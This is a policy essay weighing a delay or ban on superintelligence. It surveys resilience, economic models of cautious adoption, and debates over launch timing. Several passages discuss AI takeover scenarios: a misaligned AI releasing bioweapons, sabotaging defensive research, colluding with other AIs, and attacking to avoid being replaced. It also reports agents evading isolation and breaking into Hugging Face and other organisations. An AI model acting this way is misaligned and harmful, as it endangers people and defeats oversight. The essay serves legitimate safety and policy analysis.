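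The record on older dangers is mixed. Bernardi and colleagues note that pedestrian deaths on British roads fell, partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, but that society took decades to act on smoking after its harm was widely understood. Kapoor and Narayanan, who favour resilience, acknowledge that the US government has neglected it because Congress would have to fund it and many agencies would have to cooperate for years, whereas the president can restrict a few companies with one order.

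Given that asymmetry, the government most likely to restrict AI by decree may be one that finds the slower work of resilience too hard, in which case the delay would leave society about as exposed as before. A treaty could guard against this by requiring members to show progress on resilience before they lift the limits, but they would first need to agree on how to measure that progress. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes defining the kind of shock a society should survive, identifying the capacities that would help it do so, and then designing measurements for them.

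### Whether defence needs the AI that people restrict

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) argued that the United States needed AI systems that detect and contain attacks. Glasswing fits this view, since its partners found the flaws with a frontier model. If a moratorium had begun in 2024, the flaws would still have been there, but neither attackers nor defenders would have had Mythos to find them.

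A halt to further training would not remove existing models, and a restriction can still let people run them. Under the proposal for inference-only chips, defenders could spend ten years checking the world's software with today's models. Buterin's emergency cut in compute would be worse for defenders because it would also idle the chips that run defensive AI. Blunt restrictions can also disable defensive AI by accident. Muhammad Amir, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, says that when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026, the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone.

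Much of the work of making society harder to harm doesn't require frontier AI. People can already install air filters, stockpile masks and give hospitals backup generators.

### Against a system that finds new attacks

Everything so far concerns known kinds of attack, mostly by people using AI. Toner says her argument does not cover AI takeover, because humanity has long experience with bad actors using new tools but no experience with machines smarter than humans.

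There may be no adaptation buffer against a misaligned model. The buffer depends on the time between when a leading company has a capability and when an attacker does, which is zero if the model itself is the attacker. As Lawfare points out, some of the most serious future risks might come from models that companies use internally, which rules on public release don't cover. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during such internal use.

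The best-known debate on whether defences could stop a superintelligence concerns *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by AI Futures Project leader Daniel Kokotajlo and others. In its darker ending, a misaligned AI secretly spreads biological weapons through major cities and then kills almost everyone. Buterin objects that the AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences do not improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install filters and virus sensors. He also expects software security to end up favouring defenders, because developers with AI that good could find every important flaw before release. The defences would not have to be perfect, because an AI that already held a comfortable position might not risk an attack that had a high chance of partly failing.

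In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) replies that Buterin is relying on friendly AI. Buterin wants people to have personal AI systems that are loyal to them, but in the scenario nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. In the same discussion, Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, objects more generally that a superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any humans have thought of, so blocking the known ways is weak evidence of safety. The best defensive technology would also come from the most capable AI systems, and if those were all misaligned, they could fail to produce it or produce poor versions.

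Tom Davidson, another participant, thinks such sabotage would be risky for the AI. A company could ask human experts for their fifty best ideas for defence and compare them with the AI's list. If the AI had missed an excellent one, people would have reason to suspect it and could retrain it. Kokotajlo answers that the AI could fund many impressive defences while neglecting the few that would stop it, and that people would never agree on whether this was malice or a difference of opinion. He accepts that things would be different if the whole company already distrusted its AI.

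Davidson also argues that a takeover would require factories and machines that take years to build, so defenders whose AI was six months behind might still have time to respond. Kokotajlo fears that a six-month lag would be too long. But if nobody can align any AI, there may be no friendly AI to defend with. Lukas Finnveden suggests that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils, in which case having many competing developers would not protect anyone.

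Kokotajlo's side has the stronger argument if alignment has failed completely, because the defences that might match a superintelligence need an AI that people can trust. Filters and well-tested software would still make an attack harder, and Kokotajlo expects a real conflict to be messier than the one in his scenario. He also agrees with Buterin that defence would have a better chance if superintelligence came later.

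Defences may matter more against misaligned systems that are not superintelligent. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* argues that such a system might attack despite poor odds, either because it overestimates its chances or because it expects its developer to replace it within months and prefers a small chance of success to certain defeat. Patched software and alert operators could stop such an attack, and the attempt would warn everyone else.

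Resilience can therefore lower the total risk more when more of the danger comes from systems that defences can stop. Suppose that building AI carries a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe, with 10 percentage points from systems that better defences could stop and 20 from superintelligence. Defences that halved the risk from the weaker systems but did nothing about superintelligence would lower the total to 25 per cent. If the proportions were reversed, the same defences would lower it to 20 per cent. If a restriction ended so abruptly that developers went almost straight to superintelligence, the weaker systems would have little time to do harm, and defences against them would reduce the total risk much less.

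## How evidence, institutions and human ability could change during a delay

Better defences reduce the harm once somebody has built a dangerous system. A delay could also make it less likely that anybody builds one, if people use the time to find out how dangerous superintelligence would be. They could learn that without learning how to align it, just as an engineer can work out that a bridge will collapse without being able to design one that stands.

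Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that building superintelligence with current methods would be catastrophic. Suppose also that if the danger is real, waiting gives people a 50 per cent chance of discovering it, and that a discovery leads to a lasting ban. Waiting then reduces the risk from 30 to 15 per cent, which is the chance that people miss a real danger and build anyway, even though alignment research has yielded nothing.

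People also learn something if they look for a danger and find none. This happens in 85 of every 100 cases. The danger is real in 15 of those, so the chance that building is catastrophic is then about 18 per cent.

More generally, the total risk is 30 per cent × (1 − *r* × *a*), where *r* is the chance that people discover a real danger in time and *a* is the chance that the discovery leads to a lasting ban.

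| Chance of discovering a real danger | Risk if every discovery leads to a lasting ban | Risk if half do | Risk if one in five does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 27% | 29% |
| 50% | 15% | 22.5% | 27% |
| 80% | 6% | 18% | 25% |

If governments act on only one discovery in five, even excellent research into the danger lowers the risk by only about five points.

### Waiting before an irreversible step

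*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models when it is worth holding back a new technology to learn about it first. In the model, an economy can switch, one sector at a time, from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, and if it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back.

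In their worked example, there is a 20 per cent chance that such a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives after 20 years on average, a 5 per cent chance each year, and traps half of the sectors that have switched by then. A sector that switches at the start therefore has about a 0.5 per cent chance of getting trapped in the first year (0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5). Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. By their formula, the chance falls from 20 to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one and to 3 per cent after 40.

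In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best policy is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add the others gradually. This takes about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 if it improves 1.8 points faster. The more promising technology spreads more slowly because they assume that a more powerful technology does more damage when people misuse it, and because a few years' delay matters less when most of the gains lie far in the future.

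These results depend on the assumption that society learns at the same rate however little it uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. That is reasonable for disinformation, but much less so for a superintelligence that nobody has built. Ten years without one would be poor evidence that building one is safe. Acemoglu and Lensman also measure damage in lost output and assume that people survive to change course, so their figure of 40 to 60 years cannot be used to estimate how long to delay superintelligence.

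Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this kind of learning "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing. (He is not Li Gan, the economist whose models of pauses appear above.) In his model, people notice harm only by using AI, and the more they use it, the more likely they are to notice.

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but has a 30 per cent chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 4 in each period. Using it has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 4, or −0.2, per period, so people who could never learn whether it is harmful would not use it. But suppose they would find out by using it fully in the first period. They could then stop if it is harmful and continue if it is harmless, which gives them a 70 per cent chance of gaining 1 in the second period. Ignoring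 discounting, the expected gain of 0.7 in the second period exceeds the expected loss of 0.2 in the first, so the trial is worth doing.

If people cannot stop once they have started, full use loses 0.2 in both periods and they should not begin. Even then, a small change in the numbers can justify a partial trial. If the chance of harm is 27 per cent, for example, the best choice is to use AI at about 45 per cent of full scale in the first period and expand if nothing goes wrong.

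Gans has in mind harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which leave people able to respond. Nobody could learn from a trial that caused extinction, so his argument supports using weaker AI widely and watching what happens, but not building superintelligence to see whether it is lethal. In a separate paper, Gans finds that making developers liable for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance. That finding has the same limit, because nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

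*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) describes a company that decides how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. The company learns from each increase and also from the passage of time, since some side effects take years to appear. It tends to take too much risk because it does not bear all the harm or because it gains more than its share if things go well.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much the technology may grow in each period. The regulator sets each new cap based on what people have learned. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better worst-case guarantee when the regulator may not know what the company knows or how much risk it likes to take. If a company goes slower than the limit, it does so because it sees a reason for caution, and that caution benefits everyone else too. The proof assumes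 that the regulator can enforce the cap.

They add that a technology can become less dangerous over time, for instance as governments write laws, but that this is harder once the technology has reached a large scale. Suppose new laws and institutions have a 3 per cent chance each year of removing the danger while a technology stays at its present level. Waiting ten years would then cut a 30 per cent risk to about 22 per cent. If the technology kept growing and the yearly chance fell to 1 per cent, the risk after ten years would still be about 27 per cent. For a misaligned superintelligence, the yearly chance may be close to zero at any scale, because it is hard to see what law would restrain it.

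### Evidence that comes from building

A delay could slow the gathering of evidence, because the most convincing evidence of danger comes from building and running AI systems. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a pause now looks premature, because more powerful models had done no significant harm and had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in a version of their paper dated 2 June 2026, six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

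METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, investigated the break-in and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI was supposed to have isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents' actions seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. One of those models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

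If governments had halted AI development in 2024, none of this would have happened, and nobody would have learned from it. A halt that began now would preserve the evidence. Researchers could spend years studying the models that did these things, without anyone training a stronger one.

However, people who already disagreed can read the break-ins differently. Someone who fears misalignment sees systems that pursued a high score by means their developers never intended, while someone else sees agents that OpenAI had told to hack in a flawed test environment. How much the break-ins should change anyone's mind depends on how much more likely they were if superintelligence is dangerous than if it is not. If they were twice as likely, a person who had put the probability of danger at 30 per cent should raise it to about 46 per cent (0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.7)). If they were equally likely, the estimate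 should stay at 30 per cent.

A misaligned system might also behave well until it was strong enough to win, so there may be no clear warning to find. People who found nothing would then have little reason to lower their estimate from 30 to 18 per cent, as in the opening example. For such a danger, *r* may be small however long they wait.

### What people did with the evidence

Discovering a danger helps only if somebody acts on it. In July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face break-in, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They wanted the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let the world deliberately slow frontier AI. They argued that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that slowing down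 alone would put any company or country at too great a disadvantage.

The signatories asked for the ability to slow AI development but did not ask anyone to use it yet. Some wanted more, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote in a personal comment that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the company Safe Superintelligence, warned that the effort would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

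President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence on 29 September, according to the Associated Press. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor could make outsiders more likely to hear of a danger, but the accord does not require a company to stop building if the auditor finds one.

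The United States and China also agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a first meeting by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*), which is a different aim from restricting it.

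The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that a meeting between Trump and President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue on AI. Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also said they would keep competing. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He and Xi planned to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

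None of these steps limits what anyone may train. The strictest responses to the year's incidents were the halts and delays that companies imposed on themselves, and by the end of November Amodei was asking for waiting periods to be required by law. The break-ins did far less damage than a catastrophe would, so they are a weak test of how governments would react to something worse. Still, the response to them suggests that *a* was low in 2026. For evidence to produce a ban, either the evidence would have to be much stronger or governments would have to be more ready to act on it.

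In his interview with Wiblin, Ord argues that people dismiss an agreement between the United States and China too readily because they imagine the two countries' leaders debating a danger that is still abstract and controversial. He thinks that if progress is gradual, increasingly capable systems will make the threat visible. He also doubts the alternative, in which one country builds superintelligence first and uses it to disarm the other. But if progress is sudden, as many advocates of a halt fear, governments may get no further warning.

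### Keeping a restriction in place

Barnett and Scher want governments to prepare an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical tools to monitor AI development and halt it on demand, before they agree that they need to use it. They argue that even people who doubt that AI will be misaligned should want it, because the same tools would help against terrorism and conflict between states. A restriction could therefore keep some of its support even if fear of misalignment faded.

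Preparation also matters because public attention to a frightening event fades. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 per cent of voters support a strict ban just after a serious incident, and that support halves every two years. Support would stay above 50 per cent for about 16 months. A government that needed three years to register chips, hire inspectors and negotiate a treaty would not be ready until after it had lost majority support, whereas one that had done this work in advance could act within weeks.

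A successful ban would also prevent the incidents that remind people why they wanted it. After ten quiet years, voters might conclude that the danger was never real. Inspectors could counter this by publishing the violations they catch and the results of tests on older models. They would also learn from experience, as nuclear inspectors did when they missed Iraq's weapons programme and then started looking for undeclared sites. A treaty that could not adapt to its failures would probably lose support.

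Koh and Sanguanmoo offer another reason to expect some rules to last. They prove that, among the rules with the best worst-case guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later. By contrast, the regulator would want to drop a fixed ban if new evidence showed that some banned systems were safe, and companies that expected this could prepare for it. But they assume a regulator whose aims never change. An election can bring in one that cares more about growth or about beating China, much as a change of US president led to the end of the Iran nuclear deal.

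A long restriction would have to survive repeated political change. Ord's median date for AI that could take over the world if it wanted to is 2038. Americans will hold three presidential elections before then, and he thinks nobody can know which party will be in power, or whether the United States and Europe will still be allies. If each election carried a 20 per cent chance of a president who would leave an AI treaty, the treaty would have about an even chance of surviving all three.

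Lobbying would threaten a ban most in its first years, but it could later help sustain it. If the ban held for a decade, some AI companies would make their money from permitted products, and they might then defend rules that kept out riskier competitors.

Norms can last without inspectors, but they take time to form. Ord gives the example of votes for women in Britain, where men agreed to share their power partly because they came to think it was right. An economist who assumed that people pursue only their own interests would have predicted that this would never happen. Ord would like a similar change in attitudes to research that makes AI reasoning impossible for people to read. Current models write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, which gives people a chance to notice a bad intention. A developer could make a model somewhat more capable by giving that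 up, but Ord thinks research of this kind could be among the most harmful ever carried out. A norm against it would protect one of the main ways of discovering a danger in time.

Stronger institutions also carry risks. Barnett and Scher judge that a worldwide halt would carry a low risk of losing control of AI but a medium risk of locking in bad values or a bad regime. Officials who could inspect every data centre in the world could abuse that power, and the fear of abuse would give opponents a credible reason to repeal the ban.

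### Making people more intelligent

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, suggest also using the time to make some people much more intelligent, so that they can solve the problems that today's researchers have not. Yudkowsky has long complained that people in the field cannot tell a promising alignment plan from a hopeless one. He hopes sufficiently capable researchers would recognise when a plan was going to fail.

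The most likely methods of raising human intelligence are slow. Parents who use IVF can already choose among embryos by their genes, but *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated an average gain of only about 2.5 IQ points with the technology of the time. Better genetic predictors would raise that figure, and editing many genes at once might raise it much further, if scientists learned to do it safely. Even then, a child conceived in 2027 would not finish a doctorate until the early 2050s. Gene therapy or brain implants for adults would be faster, but nobody has shown that either can make a healthy adult much more intelligent.

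A restriction would therefore have to last for decades. If it had a constant 2 per cent chance of lapsing each year, it would have a 55 per cent chance of lasting 30 years. At 5 per cent a year, that chance would fall to 21 per cent. Smarter people might make a restriction harder to sustain, because some of them would probably work on more efficient algorithms, and a cap on computing power would lose its effect faster.

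The plan also conflicts with the norm against breeding genetically superior humans, which Ord presents as a model for AI. Governments would have to weaken that norm to create a generation of brilliant alignment researchers by genetic means, while asking everyone to accept a new norm against superintelligence.

Even if human enhancement succeeded, the enhanced researchers would still have to solve alignment. If it proved unsolvable, or too hard for them, building superintelligence would be as dangerous as before. The prospect of enhancement gives people who are pessimistic about alignment research a reason to doubt that it will make no progress, but it doesn't show that delay helps if there is none.

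### Choosing not to build superintelligence at all

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that people should decide against building superintelligence and develop narrower tools, rather than spend the delay preparing for it. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter.

He defines AGI by three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at least at the level of the most capable humans. In his view, the combination makes a system able to replace people and hard for them to control. An AI that lacks one of the three can still be extremely useful. It might be brilliant at designing drugs but useless at anything else, or know about everything but act only with a person's approval. He calls such systems Tool AI and expects them to bring most of what people want from AI in medicine, science and education.

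To stop developers from combining all three properties, Aguirre would require them to report the computing power they use and would put hard caps on it. The caps would cover running AI as well as training it, so that a system could not think or act too quickly for people to follow. He would enforce them partly through security features in the chips. Developers who combined high levels of all three would be strictly liable for any harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Developers of more limited systems would have legal protection from this liability.

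Aguirre thinks superintelligence would concentrate power in a few companies, put most people out of work and tempt rival states into war even if it did exactly what its developers wanted, so his case for a moratorium does not depend on alignment research failing. He allows that humanity might one day choose to build something more powerful, once it had the science and institutions to do so safely. If alignment research yields nothing, those conditions will never be met and the moratorium will become permanent.

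Tool AI could help the moratorium last, because people would give up less by keeping it. Suppose a ban on almost all new AI had a 5 per cent chance of lapsing each year, and a ban that left people with good tools had a 1 per cent chance. The first would have an 8 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, and the second a 61 per cent chance. These annual rates are invented, but it is plausible that access to tools would make a ban last longer, since governments have found it easier to give up a weapon when they had another way to defend themselves.

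It is less clear that anyone could enforce the distinction between tools and AGI. A general, highly intelligent model that only answers questions becomes far more autonomous when somebody adds software that lets it act repeatedly without approval. Adding such software takes far less computing power than training the model, so inspectors would have to monitor how people use permitted systems, which is harder than monitoring a few large data centres. Companies would also have a strong reason to add it, because a business whose AI waits for human approval at every step will often lose to one whose AI does not.

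AI tools that remain legal could weaken the ban. An AI that designs better chips or finds more efficient algorithms may be narrow enough for Aguirre's rules to allow, but it would shorten the time until a small group could train a superintelligence in secret. Governments could forbid those tools, but many others, including ordinary coding assistants, would indirectly speed up the same research.

Since Aguirre wrote his plan in March 2025, companies have deployed systems that are much more autonomous, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face could plan and cooperate without anyone's approval. Governments that adopted his plan now would have to decide whether to withdraw some of the agents that businesses already use. Acemoglu and Lensman's warning about sectors that cannot switch back applies here, because agents become harder to withdraw as more businesses depend on them.

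## What extra years are worth and what they cost

If people learn nothing about the danger and build no better defences, the risk will be the same when the restriction lapses after twenty years. But people will still have had those twenty years of life. Similarly, few patients refuse medical treatment just because it can only postpone death.

The value of such a delay depends on what people count. In the earlier example, somebody builds a dangerous system in year 5 without a restriction or in year 25 with one, and the system has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, with the same chance of dying each year, and would live no longer if the AI turned out well. A person alive today can then expect about 22 more years without the restriction and about 29 with it. For eight billion people, that adds up to roughly 56 billion extra years of life,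 even though the restriction doesn't lower the risk of catastrophe.

Someone who cares only about humanity's long-run survival would see no gain in the extra twenty years and might see a small loss, since a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could end civilisation in that time.

For people alive today, the gain from delay becomes a large loss if a superintelligence that went well would let them live much longer. If it raised their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, building it in year 5 would give each of them about 622 expected years of life. Building it in year 25 would give them about 393, because more of them would die of ordinary causes before they could benefit.

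### Bostrom's case for an early launch

The figures of 40 and 1,400 years come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so a person of median age has roughly 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). If *x* is the chance that an immediate launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97 per cent.

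Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. By the same formula, it would be only 33 per cent if a successful launch added 20 years to people's lives. It also falls if people care less about the distant future. Bostrom tries a discount rate of 3 per cent, which makes each year count for about 3 per cent less than the one before. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, this rate lowers the threshold to about 44 per cent, or to 72 per cent if life after a good launch is also twice as good as life today.

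People could also wait while safety work lowers the risk. In Bostrom's timing model, a launch after *t* years gives each person an average of

(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) ÷ *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) ÷ *m*₁ years.

Here *m*₀ is today's yearly death rate (1 ÷ 40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1 ÷ 1,400), *p*₀ is the initial risk of catastrophe, and *r* is how fast safety work reduces it. The first part counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The total is highest at

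*t* = ln(*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)) ÷ *r*,

or at zero if that number is negative. The delays below follow from this formula.

| Yearly fall in the risk, as a share of what remains | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% | If it starts at 95% | If it starts at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | 31 years | 36 years |
| 5% | 9 years | 21 years | 22 years |
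| 10% | 9 years | 15 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 4 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| 90% | 20 months | 2 years | 2 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If safety improves very slowly, waiting a year barely reduces the risk while people go on dying. If it improves very fast, the risk is soon so low that there is little reason to wait longer.

If alignment research yields nothing, only the first row applies. Waiting doesn't reduce the risk, so the best choice under the model is to launch at once if the risk is below 97 per cent and never to launch if it is above. Yudkowsky and Soares, who regard catastrophe as almost certain, could accept all of Bostrom's assumptions about lifespans and still want a permanent ban.

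Bostrom's more detailed models assume that safety work speeds up once developers have a system ready to launch, because they can then test that system and use it in their research. In these models, the biggest gains come within weeks or months, and progress slows after about a year. He therefore suggests moving quickly until AGI is technically possible and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. If researchers learned nothing from the finished system, the pause would have no purpose in his models.

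### How many people die during a short delay

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, thinks Bostrom's death rate is significantly too high (*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, 2026). An average of 40 remaining years, with a constant death rate, means that 2.5 per cent of people die each year. Carlsmith points out that about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people actually die each year, which is 0.75 per cent. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives nearly the same rate.

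The two rates differ because many people are young and will die decades from now. Bostrom's figure is reasonable for comparing a launch with no launch at all, but Carlsmith's is better for a delay of a few years, where the only lives lost are those of people who die during the delay.

With no safety progress, a one-year delay gives people about one more year of life but reduces the years they could expect from a launch by 0.75 per cent. If the risk is 50 per cent, they could expect 700 years, so they lose 5.25 years to gain one. If the risk is 95 per cent, they could expect only 70, so they lose about half a year to gain one. The gain equals the loss at a risk of about 90 per cent, compared with 97 per cent at Bostrom's death rate.

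The answer also varies with age. At a 50 per cent risk, a healthy 20-year-old would give up about half an expected year of life to gain one by waiting, and so should prefer to wait. Someone with a 5 per cent chance of dying that year would give up 35 expected years for the same gain. Bostrom accepts that no single date is best for everyone. He argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should favour one.

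### People and preferences the calculation leaves out

Bostrom's model counts the remaining years that eight billion living people would lose if everyone died, but gives no weight to the loss of all future generations. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström was shocked by this choice, because Bostrom's earlier work did much to make the distant future a serious concern in ethics. Häggström accuses him of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one under attack. In his view, readers would conclude that superintelligence should arrive soon, while Bostrom could say he had only worked out what one perspective implies.

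Häggström also thinks that Bostrom substitutes well-being for what people want. He doubts that ordinary people would accept a 95 per cent chance, or even a 1 per cent chance, of everyone dying in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. Many people also want their grandchildren to have children, and would want this even if they could live for centuries.

Bostrom thinks concern for other people roughly cancels out, because grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while young people might want a faster launch for their grandparents' sake. This covers only concern for people who are already alive, and he says in the paper that he leaves future generations for later work. Replying to readers, he added that he would not endorse the existing-people perspective as the whole truth, but that it might form part of a more plausible view and is therefore worth working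 out. He also argued that governments in practice care far more about their present citizens than about people in the distant future.

This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it gives policymakers little reason to accept a 97 per cent risk. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

Averages also don't show who lives and who dies. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 96 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would count as an improvement, because the average would be 56 years (0.04 × 1,400), compared with 40 now. Bostrom also tries a version in which extra years count for less the longer a life already is. That version favours somewhat longer waits, but it doesn't account for whether the people who die agreed to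 the gamble.

Häggström's strongest objection is to the lack of consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, just as a surgeon asks the patient before operating. A delay would leave time to seek that consent, whether or not alignment research progresses.

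### Danger from other sources

Delay could also harm future generations, because humanity faces other dangers while it waits. A superintelligence that went well might prevent nuclear war or stop an engineered pandemic. Binder proposed a rule for this trade-off in 2021. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard.

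Suppose that *p* is the risk from launching and *λ* is the yearly background risk. If the only aim is for humanity to reach a safe future, its chance of success with a launch in year *t* is

e^(−*λt*) × (1 − *p*).

Waiting helps as long as 1 − *p*, the chance that a launch goes well, grows each year by a percentage greater than *λ*, the annual background risk of existential catastrophe. If a year of safety work lowers *p* from 50 to 49 per cent, the chance of a good launch rises from 50 to 51 per cent, a proportional gain of 2 per cent. Carlsmith puts the background risk at about 0.1 per cent a year, so in this case waiting is clearly worth it.

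Counting future generations can delay the best launch date by decades. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a twentieth of its remaining value each year. In Bostrom's model, which counts only existing people, the best time to launch is after nine years, when the risk is still 32 per cent. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the best time under Binder's rule, which also counts future generations, is after about 64 years, when the risk is about 2 per cent.

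If safety doesn't improve at all, the rule always favours launching immediately, because waiting adds background risk without reducing the launch risk. The loss from waiting is small, however. At a 50 per cent launch risk, a twenty-year delay lowers the chance of reaching a safe future from 50 to 49 per cent. Better defences or wiser governments would make up for that loss if they lowered the launch risk by just over one percentage point in those twenty years.

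More strangely, under the rule, a launch with a 99 per cent chance of killing everyone is better than never launching. A constant background risk will eventually destroy humanity, so a 1 per cent chance of safety is better than none. But if that risk is 0.1 per cent a year, civilisation would last another thousand years on average without superintelligence. The rule gives no weight to the lives people would live in that time, and it assumes that they would find no other way to make the world safer. Anyone who rejects either assumption can still favour a permanent ban.

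McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, compared the benefit of delaying superintelligence with the risk from other dangers in the meantime. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by one percentage point. For the other dangers he used Toby Ord's estimates, under which the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, environmental damage and natural pandemics comes to about 0.003 per cent a year. On these figures, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

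New technologies could be much more dangerous. From Ord's estimates, McAleese calculates a risk of about 8 per cent this century from engineered pandemics and other future inventions. Spread evenly over the century, the risk each year is about a twelfth of the yearly improvement he expects from alignment research, but it may not be spread evenly. If superintelligence arrived before a dangerous new biological technology, it could help people control that technology, whereas a delay might leave them to face both dangers in turn. McAleese therefore thinks delay would increase the total risk if other technologies were more dangerous than AI, or if the danger from them were growing quickly.

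He calls his estimates very uncertain and hopes only that they are within a factor of ten. If alignment research yielded nothing, the one-point yearly improvement he estimates would disappear, and each year of delay would add slightly under 0.1 percentage points to the total risk.

Governments could reduce the background risk during a delay by slowing other dangerous technologies as well, as McAleese recommends. However, existing AI systems may raise that risk by helping more people make biological weapons. Carlsmith also says that superintelligence might not remove the other dangers quickly, and that the first years after its arrival could themselves be dangerous. If so, a delay adds less background risk than these models suggest.

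### Harms that restrictions cause

Carlsmith favours restraint, but he warns that some forms could do more harm than good. He worries most about concentrated power. Within one country, a regulator can approve an AI system without controlling it, just as the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any. But rival countries have no neutral body that they all trust, so the job of stopping dangerous projects could fall to a single international project that builds AI itself, or to one country with overwhelming military power.

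Enforcement also becomes more intrusive as algorithms improve, because inspectors would have to police research as well as chips. Carlsmith finds the surveillance this could require much scarier than controls on chips.

A treaty that allows some development would also require inspectors to see how a new system works before approving it, and China and the United States would each expect the other's inspectors to pass on what they learned. The leading country might have to give up its technical lead to get an agreement. A complete halt avoids this, but it also loses the benefits of any system that could have passed inspection.

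Restraint could also help authoritarian governments. Democracies might regulate their own companies while other countries kept developing AI, or a treaty might give those countries time to catch up. Amodei gives a similar reason for opposing a halt. Carlsmith thinks people concerned about AI safety have often been too reluctant to admit this trade-off, sometimes because they doubt anyone could control a superintelligence. If alignment research had failed completely, that doubt would be justified, and an authoritarian government would gain nothing lasting by building a superintelligence first. But it could still use weaker AI to watch its citizens or win a war.

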